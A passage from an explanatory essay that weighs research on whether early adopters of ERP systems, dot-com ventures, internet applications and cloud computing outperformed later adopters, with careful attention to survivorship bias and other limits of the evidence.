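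Their average also combines two groups with different results. Firms that went on to add software for managing suppliers or customers had sales per employee more than 30% higher than firms without a working ERP system. Firms that stopped at ERP had sales per employee about 7% lower than firms without a working system, and their return on assets was about 10% lower. Aral and colleagues call this pattern a "virtuous cycle", in which firms that succeed with one system invest in the next.

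If they are right, that is a good reason to start early, because a firm that succeeds sooner can begin the next round sooner. But the cycle only helps firms that succeed, and a firm that went live early with a system that didn't suit it would be worse off than one still waiting.

The gap between purchase and go-live also matters to a firm that feels it must buy before its competitors. Suppose one firm signs a contract in January 1996 and takes three years to install the system, while a competitor signs in January 1997 and takes 18 months. The competitor goes live six months earlier. ERP installations typically took one to three years, so how well a firm ran its project could easily matter more than when it signed. Nothing in Aral and colleagues' results suggests that signing the contract brings any gain by itself.

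### Early adopters and late adopters

Kevin Hendricks, Vinod Singhal and Jeff Stratman published the most direct comparison in 2007. They studied 186 announcements of ERP adoption between 1991 and 1999, and found moderate evidence that profitability improved after installation but no evidence that shareholder returns did. The improvement in profitability was stronger among early adopters, those that adopted in 1997 or earlier. Tian and Xu (2015) summarise the study in a table of earlier research in *How Do Enterprise Resource Planning Systems Affect Risk?*

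This evidence supports moving early, and it concerns profit rather than market share. It has at least two possible explanations. One is that early adopters may have gained while few of their competitors had the same software, then lost that edge as it spread. Markus and Tanis mention analysts' worry that if all firms in an industry installed the same package, as semiconductor makers were doing, none could get ahead through better processes.

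The other explanation is that the late adopters, those that adopted in 1998 and 1999, were rushing to beat the Year 2000 date problem. Many had to replace their systems whether or not they were ready to reorganise around new ones. If haste was the cause, a firm that took its time and adopted in 2003 might have done as well as one that adopted in 1995.

*Further evidence on financial analysts' reaction to enterprise resource planning implementation announcements* (Ho, Liu and Tsay, 2008) offers a little support for the second explanation. It found weak evidence that financial analysts reacted less positively to firms that adopted in the middle of the wave than to those that adopted early or late, and it suggests that the rush of 1998 and 1999 could be the reason. Analysts' reactions are only opinions about the future, but if adopting earlier were simply better, analysts would have reacted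 least positively to the late adopters.

Working to a deadline did not always end badly, though. Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006), in *Value implications of investments in information technology*, found that the market value of Fortune 1000 companies rose, on average, with what they spent on preparing for the year 2000. They argue that companies also used this work to modernise systems that they could later connect to customers and suppliers. According to Tian and Xu's summary, the gain was clear only in industries that information technology was transforming, and was absent or even negative in some others. The deadline was also real, unlike a vendor's warning that time is running out, because a company that missed it might have been unable to send out correct bills.

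The evidence on share prices is mixed. Tian and Xu list a study of 347 ERP adoption announcements from 1990 to 1998, in which share prices reacted positively. Morris, in *Measuring The Impact Of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems On Shareholder Value*, followed 145 firms that implemented ERP between 1994 and 2003 and found abnormal returns, meaning returns above what investors would normally expect, for the first five years after implementation. Hendricks and colleagues found no abnormal returns. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Hendricks and colleagues started from announcements, and some firms that announce a system never get it working. A sample of firms that did implement one would leave out these worst projects.

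*The impact of ERP systems on firm and business process performance* (Wieder, Booth and colleagues, 2006) found that the longer firms had used ERP, the better their overall performance. This could mean that learning takes years, as it did with cash machines, but survivorship bias could produce the same pattern.

Early adopters also had to use early versions of the software, and some later had to install ERP again. *Learning from adopters' experiences with ERP* (Markus, Axline and colleagues, 2000) covers 16 companies in North America and Europe, several of which were on their second installation. A Canadian semiconductor maker had served as a test site for an early ERP package and was starting again with new software by 1998. A European electronics company first installed ERP in 1990 and later had to repeat the installation. Its managers were extremely satisfied with the result, but a company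 that waited until 1997 might have had to pay for only one installation.

### Could a firm still be early in 2006?

*First-Mover (Dis)Advantages of Investment in Innovative IT Applications*, a conference paper (Chae, 2018), reports a less encouraging result. Among firms that invested in ERP between 2006 and 2009, early adopters did better than a control group in 2006 but worse in 2009. Chae's explanation is that complex systems once set firms apart because they were so expensive to build, but falling costs in the internet age have made any such advantage short-lived. Chae also calls the results puzzling and says they raise more questions than they answer.

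"Early" can hardly mean the same thing in Chae's study as in the one by Hendricks and his co-authors. Aral and colleagues report that by 2002 more than 75% of the world's 1,000 largest companies had installed SAP's ERP system alone. A firm that invested in 2006 was early only compared with firms that waited even longer. It bought a mature product from vendors and consultants with more than a decade of experience, and most of its larger competitors probably had one already. Chae's result is therefore better evidence about whether firms gain from hurrying once a technology is common, and it does not contradict the finding that adopters in the mid-1990s gained more than later ones.

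If benefits take about 31 months to appear, as Hitt and colleagues estimated for the 1990s, a firm that invested in 2006 would not have had them that year. Its lead in 2006 probably came from something else, and the most likely explanation is that firms with money to spare were the ones investing.

By 2009 the financial crisis had intervened. A control group removes the effect of a recession only if the recession hit both groups equally hard, and there is good reason to doubt that it did. ERP replaces some costs that a firm can cut when business is slow, such as temporary clerks, with costs that it can't. Suppose two firms each have sales of $100 million. The adopter has fixed costs of $50 million and spends another 40 cents per dollar of sales, so it makes a profit of $10 million. The other firm has fixed costs of $30 million, spends 62 cents per dollar of sales and makes $8 million. If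 sales drop by 20% at both, the adopter loses $2 million while the other firm makes $0.4 million. The adopter falls behind even though its system works as well as before, and it would be ahead again once sales recovered.

These figures are invented, and ERP might also have helped firms in the crisis by letting them cut inventory quickly. To tell a permanent reversal from a bad year, a study would need data from 2012 or 2015. No study of ERP has followed early and late adopters for nearly as long as Gómez and Palomas followed Spanish banks. Early adopters in the 1990s probably earned more for a few years, but whether they were still ahead ten years later is unknown.

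### When the schedule got tight

Markus and colleagues interviewed people at the 16 companies mentioned above to find out what went wrong in ERP projects. All 16 used software from the vendor that sponsored the research. The researchers deliberately chose companies that had had trouble, so their findings explain how projects fail but can't show how often they do.

The study divides each company's experience into three periods. The project lasts until go-live, the shakedown lasts from go-live until the company is operating normally, and most of the benefits should arrive in the final period. Success in one period was only loosely related to success in the next. A British conglomerate finished its project on time, within budget and with everything it had planned, but ran into substantial difficulties after go-live. One unit of an American industrial equipment maker fell far behind schedule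 and installed only 15% of what it had planned, yet it reported the stock reductions it had wanted. Another company installed SAP's software in four months but was later disappointed because it had not redesigned how it worked.

Some companies that had used ERP long enough to have results could not tell whether it had helped them. Several had bought it for technical reasons, such as fixing the Year 2000 date problem, and had never set any business goals for it. This is a reason to be a little wary of surveys in which executives report what a system has done for their firm.

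Many shakedown problems began during the project, when the company ran short of time. Testing and training come near the end of an installation, so managers who need to save a few weeks tend to shorten them. According to Markus and colleagues, companies were most likely to cut back on testing the links between modules, the links to older systems, custom modifications, and unusual cases such as someone entering the wrong data.

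Those are also the places where ERP is most fragile. In a company with separate systems, a mistyped order stays in one department, and experienced staff there often know what the number should have been. In an integrated system, the same mistake can set off purchases or production in departments where nobody knows enough to stop it. Poorly trained staff made more of these mistakes and could not undo them. They turned to the few colleagues who had worked on the project, who then had no time to train anyone. Some of those colleagues left for better-paid jobs.

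One small manufacturer with plants in three countries never tested its ERP modules working together. It later found many errors in the software and struggled to recover from them. A small maker of health-care equipment installed ERP in 1993, early by most standards, and finished the project acceptably despite heavy modifications to the software. After go-live, the system performed so badly that the company permanently lost business and never returned to normal operations. It had to install ERP again in 1997.

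Some ERP projects went badly for reasons other than haste. A manufacturer with sales of $175 million took about two and a half years from first idea to go-live, but it prepared poorly and lost customers permanently. It ignored its consultants' advice, changed project manager five times and started with incomplete and inaccurate data.

Hitt and colleagues describe three better-known failures, which need careful interpretation. The chocolate maker Hershey was three months late in installing software from SAP and two other vendors, and its officials partly blamed the delay for earnings about 10% below expectations. FoxMeyer, a drug distributor with about $7 billion in sales, planned to spend $65 million on its SAP system. The company later went bankrupt and sued SAP and Andersen Consulting, claiming the system was one of the reasons. Geneva Steel declared bankruptcy the day after its $8 million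 system went live.

Stories like these are weaker proof that bad software can destroy a company than people often assume, because managers who have missed a target have a reason to blame a computer system, and so does a company that is suing its supplier. Geneva Steel's new system is unlikely to have been the main cause of the company's failure, since it had been running for only a day. Hitt and colleagues do not report whether any of the three companies cut its testing short, so these cases are evidence of the harm a troubled installation can do, but not of the effects of rushing one.

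Still, the pressure to cut corners must be very common. Hitt and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 90% of ERP projects finish late or over budget, so almost every firm will at some point have to choose between finishing later and dropping some of the work.

Markus and colleagues point out that the longer a project lasts, the less the system is worth, because the benefits arrive later. This is a good reason to keep the go-live date, but a long shakedown delays the benefits too. A firm that saves two months by skipping tests and then spends six extra months correcting errors loses time overall. Those errors also affect its customers and suppliers, whereas in a test system only its own staff would have seen them.

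## Did the first movers of the dot-com years win?

While large companies were installing ERP systems, thousands of new companies, called dot-coms after the ending of their web addresses, were racing to do business on the internet. Enthusiasm for them helped push the NASDAQ, a US stock index full of technology companies, to 5,132 in March 2000. By September 2002 the index had fallen to 1,185, and shareholders had lost $4.4 trillion on paper.

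About half of the new internet companies outlived the crash, although their investors generally did badly. Many people still concluded that going first on the internet had been a mistake. A book review in CFO, a publication for finance managers, overstated the failures by putting the share of first movers that had gone bust at close to 100%.

Established companies also tried to be early by using the internet to buy supplies, serve customers and share information. They are a closer match than the start-ups for a firm deciding when to buy new software. But most research on the dot-com years is about the start-ups, which were sellers. It can show whether racing into a market made sense, but not whether a firm that bought internet technology in 1996 did better than one that waited until 2001.

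### "Get big fast"

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) describes "get big fast", a strategy that many founders and investors believed in. A start-up would enter a market before anyone else and spend heavily on advertising and equipment to win customers quickly. Some companies sold at a loss or gave their products away. Founders and investors expected that once a company was large enough, rivals would see no point in entering and it could earn back its losses.

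The strategy makes sense only if being large and early keeps rivals out, as a network effect can. At the auction site eBay, more bidders meant higher prices for sellers, which attracted more sellers, who in turn attracted more bidders. Supporters often cited Metcalfe's Law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. Ten people can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950, about a hundred times as many.

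This is a fair description of Skype, whose members call each other. But a parent who buys a doll from an online toy shop gains little from the shop's other customers. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, which Kirsch co-wrote, points out that retailers of new products, online or in shops, lack the kind of network advantage eBay had. Econlib's *The Internet and Economics* adds that even where network effects existed, they were generally too weak to free a company from the ordinary limits to growth.

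Network effects can also hurt a pioneer. *First in, First out?*, a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, found that stronger network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average. One plausible reason is that people wait to join a network until others have joined. But for radically new products and high-tech products, stronger network effects went with longer survival. Some internet businesses probably belonged in that group, so the study doesn't settle whether network effects helped or hurt dot-com pioneers.

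Switching costs could also have protected the early companies, but online customers could often leave easily. Lieberman later made this point about the taxi service Uber in *First movers*, an article from the Swiss bank Julius Baer. Uber has a network effect, because passengers want the service with the most cars and drivers want the one with the most passengers. But he doubted its lead would last, since people in Los Angeles could already switch to Lyft, a similar app.

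The third hope was economies of scale, meaning that costs per customer fall as a company grows. A company gets these savings only if it has enough customers to fill the capacity it has built. Webvan, an online grocer, had revenue of $395,000 in the first half of 1999 and lost $35.1 million. It then signed a $1 billion contract for 26 distribution centres, modelled on an unproven pilot. Each centre could handle the sales of 18 supermarkets. Webvan built three, which ran at 30 to 40% of capacity. At 35%, each order has to cover nearly three times as much of the building's fixed cost as it would at full capacity. Webvan filed for bankruptcy protection in 2001.

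Scale also gives the first mover no special advantage, because any follower that grows as large gets the same savings. Wal-Mart's size made it very efficient, but it grew slowly at first. It opened its first store in 1962 and had only 18 by 1970. By then it knew that the stores made money.

### Who was still in business in 2004

Most early studies of dot-coms looked at companies that had raised venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for part ownership, and then sold shares to the public. Few start-ups ever raise venture capital, so these studies left most start-ups out. Goldfarb and colleagues avoided this bias by starting with 1,142 business plans sent to a single venture capital fund between 1998 and 2002, most of which the fund did not back. They dropped companies that never launched a product, did not depend on the internet for revenue or had incomplete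 records, which left 788.

They then used news reports and archived web pages to find out what happened to each one. In 2004, 48% were still offering the service in their original plan, including 57 companies that another firm had bought. Kirsch and Goldfarb also estimated that about 50,000 ventures started between 1994 and 2001 to make money from the internet, according to *Industry Emergence*, a conference panel proposal (Haigh and Kirsch, 2007).

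Losing half of all companies is normal for a young industry. Goldfarb and colleagues compared the share of companies that closed each year with figures for earlier industries.

| Industry | Years | Share of firms leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Internet start-ups | 2000–04 | 14% |
| Car makers | 1900–09 | 15% |
| Car makers | 1910–11 | 21% |
| Tyre makers | 1905–20 | 10% |
| Tyre makers | 1921 | 30% |
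| Television makers | 1950–52 | 15% |
| Penicillin makers | 1943–54 | 5.6% |

*Lessons of the Last Bubble* reports a separate count of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces where businesses trade with each other. Of these, 55% were still active at least two years after the stock market reached its lowest point.

Companies that entered earlier survived more often than later entrants, but survivorship bias could explain at least some of the difference. The sample contains only companies that were looking for money in 1998 or later, so it leaves out any company that opened in 1995 and closed in 1997 but could include one that opened and closed in 2000.

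The more direct test of "get big fast" is whether companies with more money lasted longer, because the strategy required a lot of money. About 41% of the companies had raised money from private investors. Those with venture capital had raised an average of $23.5 million, and those with only other private funding $2.8 million. After allowing for a company's age and type of business, Goldfarb and colleagues found no measurable relationship between the amount raised and survival. Nearly tripling a company's funding was associated with a 2% lower risk of closing in a given year, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

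This is fairly strong evidence that money did not help companies survive, because there are good reasons to expect that it would. Investors try to pick the best companies, and a company with cash can survive a bad year. The evidence is weaker for venture capital in particular. Companies that had it were about 23% less likely to close each year. That difference could be due to chance, but so few companies had venture capital that the study might have missed a real benefit.

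One objection is that survival is the wrong measure, because a venture capital fund may close a moderately successful business that a founder with no outside investors would keep running. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore estimated the return on the 138 companies that had raised at least $3 million each. Of these, 69 had closed, 17 had paid their investors through a sale or a stock market listing, and 52 were still private. On the 86 companies whose outcome was known, investors lost 44.5% a year. Even if the other 52 had each sold for the average of the 17, the return on the whole group would have been 11.1% a year. An earlier study had put the average annual return on venture capital at 59%.

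These returns are poor, but they depend on which companies happened to be in the sample. A single $10 billion return, like Amazon's or eBay's, would have raised the figure to 27%. Investors who backed "get big fast" were hoping for rare successes like these, and a sample of 138 could easily contain none.

Hendershott (2004), whom Goldfarb and colleagues cite, followed more than 435 venture-backed internet companies. A dollar invested in them between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, after the crash. Almost all of the gain came from a handful of investments made between 1995 and 1997, so early investors did win. Hendershott thought they won because they found the most profitable opportunities early, not because the companies they backed were first in their markets.

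Goldfarb and colleagues also measured how much money a company raised, not whether it was first in its market. Their results are evidence against spending heavily to grow quickly. A company that was first and grew slowly could have done well without changing those results.

### Did the race keep other companies out?

Goldfarb and colleagues concluded from the high survival rate that too few companies entered. If founders believe that the first large company in a market will win, they will stay out once a well-funded rival has arrived. The rival then faces little competition and survives, even if its strategy is wasteful. Large start-ups also made it more expensive for everyone else to hire skilled staff. Goldfarb and colleagues think investors put too much money into each company, when the same total could have paid for more and smaller experiments. Instead of one Webvan with a $1 billion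 contract, there could have been a dozen small grocers in different cities, each trying a different way to deliver food.

The belief lasted because it took a long time to test. At Christmas 1998 online sales beat a forecast of $2.3 billion, and the press treated this as a success without asking whether the shops had made a profit. Sales at Christmas 1999 were two to three times higher, but by then people expected profits, and few companies had any. Until then, a venture capital fund could see that others were investing heavily but not whether those investments had worked. Each new investment looked like more evidence for the strategy, even though the investor might only have been following the others. The average investment in an internet company almost quadrupled between early 1996 and the summer of 2000.

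When the results came in, investors cut funding for good ideas as well as bad ones. New commitments to venture funds for internet companies dropped from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Anyone who had waited to learn from the pioneers' mistakes now had trouble raising money. Waiting can therefore be risky for a start-up even when going first brings no lasting advantage. An established firm that pays for new technology out of its own profits faces less of this risk.

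The evidence that too few companies entered is weaker than the evidence on funding. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that it consists of the survival rate alone, and that companies that were never started are hard to find. Companies might also survive for other reasons. A website costs little to run, so a small internet business, unlike a car factory, could carry on for years with hardly any customers. And the enthusiasm that discouraged some founders must have encouraged others. The number of internet companies that received venture capital rose from about 50 a quarter in early 1998 to 490 in the first quarter of 2000. Goldfarb and colleagues answer that if excitement had drawn in large numbers of weak companies, more of them should have failed. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that too few companies entered.

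### Amazon and eToys

Amazon is the usual example of a first mover that won the dot-com race, and eToys is a counterexample. Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994 to sell books online. The online toy shop eToys started in 1996, went public in 1999 and declared bankruptcy in 2001. In November 1999 its chief executive, Toby Lenk, dismissed the threat from Toys "R" Us and Wal-Mart, saying "We have first mover advantage". A senior manager at eToys said that the Toys "R" Us website "can't catch us" because learning the business took so long. Tuck School of Business' *First Mover* argues that established companies had also been learning about customers and how to run a business for many years before the internet.

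Both companies were early online shops that lost money for years. In 2002, one was bankrupt and the other, Amazon, had never had a profitable year. Amazon's first came in 2003, and at the end of 2005 its total losses since it started still exceeded its total profits by $2 billion. So whether Amazon counts as a winner depends on when you look. It is also hard to say how much of its success came from being early, because Bezos's skill, luck and investors who stayed patient for longer could all have contributed.

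It isn't clear that Amazon was a first mover. Lieberman calls it a great example of one, but also says other booksellers were online before it. Amazon can therefore be used as evidence for or against the advantage of going first, depending on whether it is counted as the pioneer of online retailing or as a late entrant to online bookselling.

Lists of successful followers are no better. Google, Facebook and Apple, which articles about first movers often mention, all followed other companies into their markets. But most companies are followers. Suppose 20 markets each have one pioneer and nine followers, and one of the ten companies in each market wins purely by luck. On average, pioneers will win two markets and followers will win 18, so a list of winners would be 90% followers even though every company had the same chance. To find out whether going first helps, we need to know how many companies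 of each kind tried.

A company could arrive after the dot-com crash and still do well. Newegg, which sells computer equipment, opened in 2001 and was the second-largest online-only retailer by 2005, with sales of $1.3 billion. FreshDirect sold groceries online in New York from one distribution centre and became profitable in about 2006, years after Webvan had failed at much the same business. These two examples don't prove that waiting is better, but they are enough to disprove a claim that latecomers never succeed.

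According to Julius Baer, Lieberman examined a wide range of internet markets in a 2007 working paper, *Did first-mover advantage survive the dotcom crash?*, and found that being first brought minimal advantage unless certain other conditions held. In the same Julius Baer article, he says that a pioneer needs luck as well as the mechanisms he had set out with Montgomery. For example, Amazon patented its one-click ordering and eBay had network effects, while eToys had little protection of either kind.

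Lieberman gave up on this dot-com study. He had trouble deciding which companies were first, and he could not settle how to treat a company that is first in one niche of a larger market, how to measure an advantage, or over how many years to measure it. "It's really hard to do an airtight study of this," he told UCLA Anderson Review. His conclusion fits the other evidence on pioneers, but he did not think the study was sound enough to finish, so the conclusion is better treated as an expert's judgement than as a result.

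### Firms that used the internet in their own business

Established firms could benefit from the internet without winning a market. A manufacturer that let its suppliers take orders online could save money even if every competitor did the same, so the failure of eToys or Webvan is no evidence that the manufacturer was wrong to start early. But established firms, like the start-ups, need a reason to expect a lead to last. The start-ups' history also suggests that it can be harmful to tell firms it is nearly too late. If the argument about too little entry is right, some founders stayed out of markets they could have entered because they thought someone else had already won. A firm told that late adopters never catch up might likewise decide there is no point in starting.

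Businesses could hardly gain a lead in the simplest uses of the internet, such as email and web browsing. By the end of 2000, about 88.6% of business establishments had basic internet use, according to research described by the San Francisco Fed (2004). *Digital Dispersion*, a census of business internet use by Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, found that basic use was close to its maximum in most industries. Advanced uses were rarer, and the industries that led in them had long been heavy users of computers.

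Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, then examined where advanced internet use brought economic gains. Their data covered 86,879 business sites with more than 100 employees each. They counted a site as an advanced user if it had committed to at least two of seven internet applications, including purchasing, customer service, technical support and ERP. In the average US county, 8.9% of sites qualified. They compared each county's share of advanced users with its wage growth between 1995 and 2000.

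Across all 2,743 counties, the relationship between advanced internet use and wage growth was positive but tiny. A county with the average level of advanced use had wage growth about a quarter of a percentage point higher than a county with none, when wages were growing by about 20%. The relationship was much stronger in 163 counties that already had high incomes, educated workers, large populations and many firms in computing-intensive industries in 1990. In these counties, advanced internet use accounted for 6.5 of the 28.6 percentage points of wage growth, compared with 0.21 of 20.5 points in the others.

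| | Wage growth, 1995–2000 | Part linked to advanced internet use |
|---|---|---|
| 163 well-off counties | 28.6% | 6.5 points |
| All other counties | 20.5% | 0.21 points |

Forman and colleagues found that the link between advanced internet use and wage growth in those 163 counties began in 1996, just after the commercial internet took off. They got similar results when they used differences in the local cost of internet technology to estimate its effect. Both findings make it more likely that the internet raised wages there, rather than arriving in places where wages would have risen faster anyway. But those were also the years of the stock market boom, and technology companies were growing in some of the same places, so the estimated effect may be a little too high.

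*The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) calls the result a puzzle, because businesses everywhere had the internet but only 6% of counties gained much from it. The likeliest explanation is that firms needed skilled people to make the technology work, who were easier to find in large, well-educated cities. This fits the J-curve account, in which most of the benefit comes from the reorganisation and training that accompany a purchase. An early adopter with nobody to run the system probably gained little from being early.

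The study does not settle whether early adopters beat late ones. It measures pay, which benefits workers but is a cost to their employers, so some firms may have had to give part of their gains to the specialists they needed. It is also about places, not firms. Since it ends in 2000, every advanced user in it was an early one, so it cannot show whether a firm that installed online purchasing in 2004, with better software and more people who knew how to use it, would have caught up quickly.

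### What investors rewarded

Share prices in these years were an unreliable measure of whether firms gained from embracing the internet. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found in 2001 that companies' share prices rose when they added "dot com" to their names, as Goldfarb and colleagues report. A company can change its name without installing any new technology or selling anything online. But some companies may have changed their names because they were moving their business to the internet, and investors could have been responding to that plan rather than the name.

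Other researchers found similar signs of enthusiasm. Website traffic helped predict an internet company's share price, even after accounting for the usual financial measures. Lamont and Thaler (2003) found that investors bought shares in technology companies that had been part of a larger company, even when they could have got the same shares for less by buying shares in the parent. If investors overpaid like this, a jump in a firm's share price after an internet announcement is weak evidence that the firm would become more productive or profitable.

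Pástor and Veronesi (2005) argue that investors were not irrational, because high NASDAQ prices reflected uncertainty about which businesses would work. It can be reasonable to pay a lot for shares in a company that may be worth nothing or may become the next eBay. That is a plausible defence of the price of a new internet company, but it is harder to apply to an old company that has only changed its name.

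## Did early adopters of cloud computing win?

An internet company that started in 1999 usually had to buy servers before it knew how many customers it would have. Amazon began renting out computing over the internet in 2006, and Microsoft, Google and others later did the same. *Cloud Computing, ICT Investments and Productivity* (Niebel and Schomburg, 2024) reports that the share of European companies using cloud services rose from 18% in 2014 to 41% in 2021.

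### What changed when firms could rent computing

Much of what firms rent is virtual machines, which are slices of a physical server that each behave like a separate computer. The provider can supply one within seconds, and the firm pays a fixed rate for as long as it keeps it. A shop that is busiest in December can now rent extra servers for a few weeks, instead of owning enough for December and leaving most of them idle in February, as it once had to.

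Low upfront costs should weaken any advantage of adopting cloud computing first, because early adopters' spending doesn't keep later ones out. Brand, Demirer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* that every firm can get the same technology on the same pricing model, regardless of location or industry. Only the largest customers get special discounts. Early adopters of the cloud also can't take the best locations before their rivals, as a bank can with a good street corner.

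Cloud services also kept getting cheaper. Niebel and Schomburg cite an estimate that the real price of Amazon's storage service fell by 17% a year between 2009 and 2016, and the price of its database service by 11%. At that rate, storage that cost $100 in 2009 would have cost about $27 in 2016. Companies that rented got the lower prices as they came, while those that bought servers in 2009 had already paid for them. Renting therefore reduces both the penalty and the reward for adopting early.

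Being able to stop paying next month also reduces the value of waiting, because a firm gives up little by trying the cloud today. This is less true of a large company with old systems, because moving them costs money it can't get back, and it often has to pay for its old data centre and the cloud at the same time. Still, for most firms, the main advantage an early adopter could have over a late one is experience.

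### Firms with the cloud and firms without it

Most studies of the cloud compare users with non-users, which is difficult because the two groups differ so much. In a French survey covering 2019, the average cloud user had sales of €370 million and the average non-user €64 million. IT staff also made up more than twice as large a share of the workforce at cloud users.

DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis (2023), in *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, used the British telephone network to get around this selection effect. Firms need a fast connection to use the cloud well, especially for sending data. Between 2009 and 2014, telephone companies equipped about 30% of the UK's exchanges for fibre broadband. Fibre speeds fell with a firm's distance from the exchange, and beyond about a kilometre fibre was hardly faster than the older broadband. The telephone network is much older than the cloud, with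 some exchanges dating from the 19th century, so a firm's distance from its exchange probably has little to do with how well the firm is run. The researchers estimated how much fibre and distance raised each firm's chance of using the cloud, and then measured how firms' results changed with that predicted use.

One study covered 8,251 firms in 2008, 2013 and 2015. Among firms that were no more than ten years old in 2008, adopting cloud computing increased employment by 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9% a year. These large percentages are growth from a small base, since the average young firm had fewer than 20 employees. Older firms that adopted it did not measurably grow. Their sales per worker rose, but by less than in young firms, and they closed some of their sites.

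The method works only if fibre helped firms solely through the cloud. DeStefano and colleagues found that firms near an exchange were not growing faster before fibre arrived, and that employment then rose only at firms within a kilometre of an exchange. They also found little sign that fibre led firms to adopt other technologies, such as online selling or ERP.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The standard error implies a plausible range for employment growth of about 5% to 25% a year. A simpler comparison of users and non-users, without the fibre data, gives an estimate of only about 5% a year for young firms. The higher, fibre-based estimate may describe firms that adopted the cloud because fibre arrived and that had the most to gain from it.

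"Young" here refers to the age of the firm, not to when it adopted cloud computing, so these results do not show that early adopters won. The data also stop in 2015, so they cannot show whether firms whose exchanges got fibre late caught up afterwards.

In *Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity*, Wang Jin, a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used hiring to identify which listed American companies were investing in the cloud. Adoption was associated with about 6.9% higher sales in the long run. Jin told MIT Sloan that the effect "grows over time", which suggests that companies learn and reorganise around the cloud. But hiring is an imperfect measure of adoption. A company that only switched to online accounting software may never have advertised for a cloud engineer, and one that was already expanding may have advertised for many.

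*Scaling up to the cloud* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2025) used differences in lightning to estimate the effect of cloud use, where the British study used telephone exchanges. Lightning disrupts network equipment, so French towns that get more of it have slower broadband and fewer cloud users. In 21,886 observations of French firms, using the cloud increased sales over five years by about 6% on average, though this estimate was only marginally significant. Smaller firms gained more than larger ones, and their extra gain came from renting software for tasks such as accounting and managing customers rather than from renting storage or computing power.

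The French surveys recorded whether a firm bought cloud services but not when it started. A firm that began in 2011 and one that began in 2015 look the same in the data, so the study cannot show whether timing mattered.

*Head in the cloud* (McMillan, Murray and colleagues, 2022) is a paper by staff of the Australian government's research body, the Productivity Commission. It found that firms using the cloud had higher turnover and higher wages per worker than similar firms that did not, and that the gains were larger in remote areas than in cities. The paper used a machine-learning method called a causal forest, which repeatedly divides firms into groups that are alike in characteristics such as size, industry and technology spending, then compares users with non-users within each group. The estimated effect was negative for a share of users that McMillan and colleagues thought too high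 to be believable, but they did not doubt that some firms lose by adopting. In an official survey from 2013–14, about 15% of businesses that used the cloud reported no benefit.

The Australian researchers also used the availability of fast broadband to try to isolate the cloud's effect, much as DeStefano and colleagues had, but their estimates were too large to be credible. This left them unsure whether the cloud had caused the gains they found. Their broadband data were less precise than the distances used in the British study, so the result does not refute that study, but it is another reason to treat 14.3% as approximate.

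The gains also vary by industry. Duso and Schiersch found that using the cloud increased output per worker at German firms in manufacturing and in information and communication services. Niebel and Schomburg compared whole industries in 17 European countries and found that cloud use was linked to productivity only in manufacturing.

These studies make a fairly good case that many firms, especially young and small ones, were right to adopt the cloud, but none shows that a firm had to adopt it early.

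### Firms that started early and firms that started late

Studies that separate early from late adopters are rare. *Digitalization*, a paper on the "edge of first movers", divides firms into first movers, followers and non-adopters. First movers in cloud computing had significantly higher value added and productivity than non-adopters. That supports adopting, but it doesn't show whether followers caught up. The paper also found that adopters had better-educated managers and workers, so part of any lead may come from education rather than early adoption.

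Brand and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a late starter can catch up. They had records of more than a billion virtual machines that nearly 100,000 firms rented from one provider between 2017 and 2023. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells cloud services. They measured how much of what a firm rented it actually needed:

compute productivity = core-hours needed ÷ core-hours rented

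A core is one of a computer's processing units, and a core-hour is one core rented for an hour. In the paper's example, a firm rents three machines for a total of 120 core-hours. It never uses the first machine, which it rents for 20 core-hours. It rents the second for another 20, but the work would fit on a machine half the size. It rents the third for 80, and that machine is the right size. The firm needed 0 + 10 + 80 = 90 of its 120 core-hours, so its compute productivity is 75%. The average firm's compute productivity was 60%.

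Firms that were new to the cloud improved their score by about 33% in the first year, equivalent to going from 45% to 60%. They improved by another 4.1% in the second year and 1.4% in the third, then stopped improving. Learning to use the cloud therefore takes about four years, whereas one car factory that economists studied took eight weeks to learn to build a new model. Brand and colleagues think the cloud takes longer because firms have to change how they are organised, for example by making engineers pay attention to what their machines cost.

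A late starter can be behind for four years, but most of the learning happens in the first year. The table applies these rates to two firms that start three years apart, with each firm's score in its first month set at 100.

| Compute productivity | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in year 0 | 100 | 133 | 139 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
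| Starts in year 3 | – | – | – | 100 | 133 | 139 | 140 |

The late starter begins 40 points behind, is 7 points behind a year later, and has caught up after three years. Suppose an experienced firm would pay $1 million a year for the computing it needs. If the late starter improves steadily through each year, it will waste about $200,000 in its first year and $30,000 in its second. The early starter wasted as much while it was learning, and probably more, because prices were higher then.

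The table assumes that late starters begin from the same point as early ones and learn at the same speed. Comparing firms that started in different years is one way to check this. From July 2022 to June 2023, Brand and colleagues tracked firms that had started in mid-2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022. After a year, the 2022 starters had about the same score as the 2021 starters had at the beginning of their second year, so there is no sign that the later group was ahead or behind.

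This evidence is limited because the two groups began only a year apart, and a firm that started in 2022 may well have had an easier time than one that started in 2012. The usage data also omit 2020 and 2021, so they don't show how firms that started in those years did in their first months. However, *Firm Productivity and Learning in the Digital Economy*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that new adopters reach the level of experienced firms within four years.

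Survivorship bias may make experience look more valuable than it is. Firms with below-average scores were 60% more likely to leave, so the groups that started earlier had lost more of their weakest firms by 2022. The 33% gain in the first year avoids this bias because it is measured on the same firms throughout.

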